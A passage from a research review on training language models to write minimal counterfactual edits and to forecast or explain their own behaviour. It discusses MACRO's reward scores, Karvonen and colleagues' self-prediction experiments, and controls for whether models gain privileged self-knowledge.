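Models trained to write counterfactuals for one task did poorly at producing working edits for the others. Training models only to name the most important word transferred better. After such training on Sentiment140, the 13B model named decisive words more often, by 7 percentage points on SNLI and 4 on AG News. When edits to tweets were no longer limited to one word, the 13B model's flip rate rose from 35% to 50% after training on counterfactuals, but the 7B model's fell slightly.

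### Rewarding validity and small size together

*MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded small edits during training instead of fixing the size of the edit. Its edits are self-generated counterfactuals, unlike iFlip's. Two sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, from 4 to 12 billion parameters, edited sentences and Bible verses in seven languages to change their topic.

For each text, the untrained model writes several candidates, and each receives a weighted sum of three scores:

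- The flip score is 1 if the model gives the target answer and 0 otherwise.
- The margin score, between 0 and 1, rises as the target answer's lead over the original answer grows. For a failed edit, it rises as support for the original answer falls.
- The edit score is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the original text.

Each text's best and worst candidates form a pair, and the model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. The training data excludes texts with no successful candidate.

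The margin score works against minimality because it is higher for edits that go well past the decision boundary. The invented candidates below, scored with equal weights, show this.

| Candidate | Flip | Margin | Edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged copy | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| changes 10% of the text and barely reaches the target | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| changes 25% of the text and reaches it easily | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 2.70 |

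A larger edit can score higher than a smaller one that also changes the answer. When Wang and colleagues removed the margin score for Qwen3 8B, its edits generally became smaller but changed the answer less often. Removing the flip score lowered the flip rate by 11.65 percentage points, and removing the edit score made the edits far larger but also more likely to change the answer.

With all three scores, the flip rate was 12.55% higher in relative terms than with a prompt that asks the model to find important words and replace them. In absolute terms, the published averages for the four models and two datasets rose from about 63% to 69%, and similarity of meaning rose slightly, from 0.65 to 0.67. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred edits alone gave a flip rate of about 68% and a similarity of 0.64, so including the rejected edits mainly made the models change less.

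Wang and colleagues conclude that their method largely mitigates the trade-off between validity and minimality. Their results show that training can raise the flip rate without making edits less similar to the original. However, nobody knows the smallest valid edits for these texts, so the results do not show how close the model's edits come to them. Researchers could measure this by testing a model trained in this way on the small tables that Mayne and colleagues used.

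### Training models to forecast the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. The model receives one of its own conversations and a proposed change to the prompt, and predicts whether that change would make a described behaviour much more or less common.

The training data came mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour, edited the prompts and sampled ten responses to each version. A change counted as effective if the frequency of the behaviour shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it shifted by 15 or less. Qwen3 8B was trained on about 37,000 of these judgements and Qwen3.5 397B on about 40,000. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the experiments on the smaller model, which cost roughly $26,000, while the larger model ran them on itself.

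Karvonen and colleagues then tested both models on the earlier questions about hints, which were not used in this training. The accuracies are calculated as before, and guessing would score 50%.

| Model and questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, online disputes | 50.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, exam questions | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, online disputes | 50.0% | 55.5% |
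| Qwen3.5 397B, exam questions | 59.0% | 72.0% |

Both models improved, but only the smaller one scored higher on the disputes than Opus 4.8, which had scored 77.5% on them from the transcript alone. The larger model still answered "yes" too rarely. It identified only 11% of the disputes in which the hint had changed its answer, though it produced no false positives.

Both models ranked effective prompt changes above ineffective ones nearly as well as Opus 4.8 did, when tested on new changes of the kind used in training. This was true even for conversations from an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour, although none of the training data came from that tool.

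Judging a proposed change is easier than proposing one. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour and name the edits that would prove the explanation. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of other edits, but misled strong models because the specific counterfactuals they gave were often wrong.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to forecast whether a narrower edit, either an inserted word or a hint such as a teacher's opinion, changed their answer. For inserted words, the correlation between forecast and effect rose from −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. For hints, it rose from about 0.03 to more than 0.60 in both models. But training on inserted words did not teach the models to forecast the effect of hints, or the reverse,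 which suggests that they had not learned a general way to work out their own likely answers.

### Whether the models learn about themselves

A model trained on thousands of edited tweets may have learned only that swapping "hate" for "love" usually reverses a sentiment rating. It would then write better edits for almost any sentiment classifier, without having learned more about its own answers.

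Some details in Doi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After they trained the 13B model to name the important word in tweets, the most frequent changes in its successful counterfactuals were deletions and common words such as "happy", "hate" and "good". For news titles, the same model named words such as "Iraq" and "Google". They take this as a sign that the model did not rely on a fixed rule, but an informed outsider would also choose different words for different tasks.

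Training the models on the correct classifications, without explanations, lowered the flip rate of their one-word edits in five of six cases, so not just any practice on the task improves the edits.

Further comparisons would show what the model has learned. For example, researchers could test whether Qwen has learned about itself by training three editors and trying all of their edits on the original, untrained Qwen.

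| Editor | Model whose answers supply the training data | What it would mean if this editor did as well as Qwen trained on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | (the standard for comparison) |
| Qwen | Llama | training teaches what usually works on such texts |
| Llama | Qwen | an outsider can learn as much about Qwen from the same examples |

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model trained to forecast its own behaviour does so better than another model trained on the same task. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each on 23,944 judgements about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The gains from training therefore did not require special access to the model's own workings. They could still include knowledge of that model's particular habits, because the other model had learned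 from the same record of its behaviour.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports the opposite result from the same kind of control. A model explained itself better than another trained model explained it, even when the other model was more capable. One task, predicting the effect of removing part of the input, used the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile or may appear only after a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes more data when the behaviour is varied.

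A model can also learn to give correct reports without using the signals they should depend on. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers trained a model to report signals inside its own network. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports bypassed those signals. Altering the signals during training fixed this. The researchers have not yet trained a different model as the explainer, which they say would test for privileged access.

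Another test is possible because training changes the model's behaviour. In the experiments of Cheah and colleagues, the labels describe the model before training, so they may be wrong for the trained model. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) finds that models' predictions match their new behaviour better than the labels do, although nothing in training rewarded this. A model that had only learned patterns in the labels should keep predicting its old behaviour, so the result is hard to explain if models learn only which changes usually matter.

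These controls all concern forecasts or reports, and nobody appears to have run them on models that write the edits. For MACRO, researchers could do so by training Gemma on the preference pairs collected from Qwen and testing Gemma's edits on Qwen.
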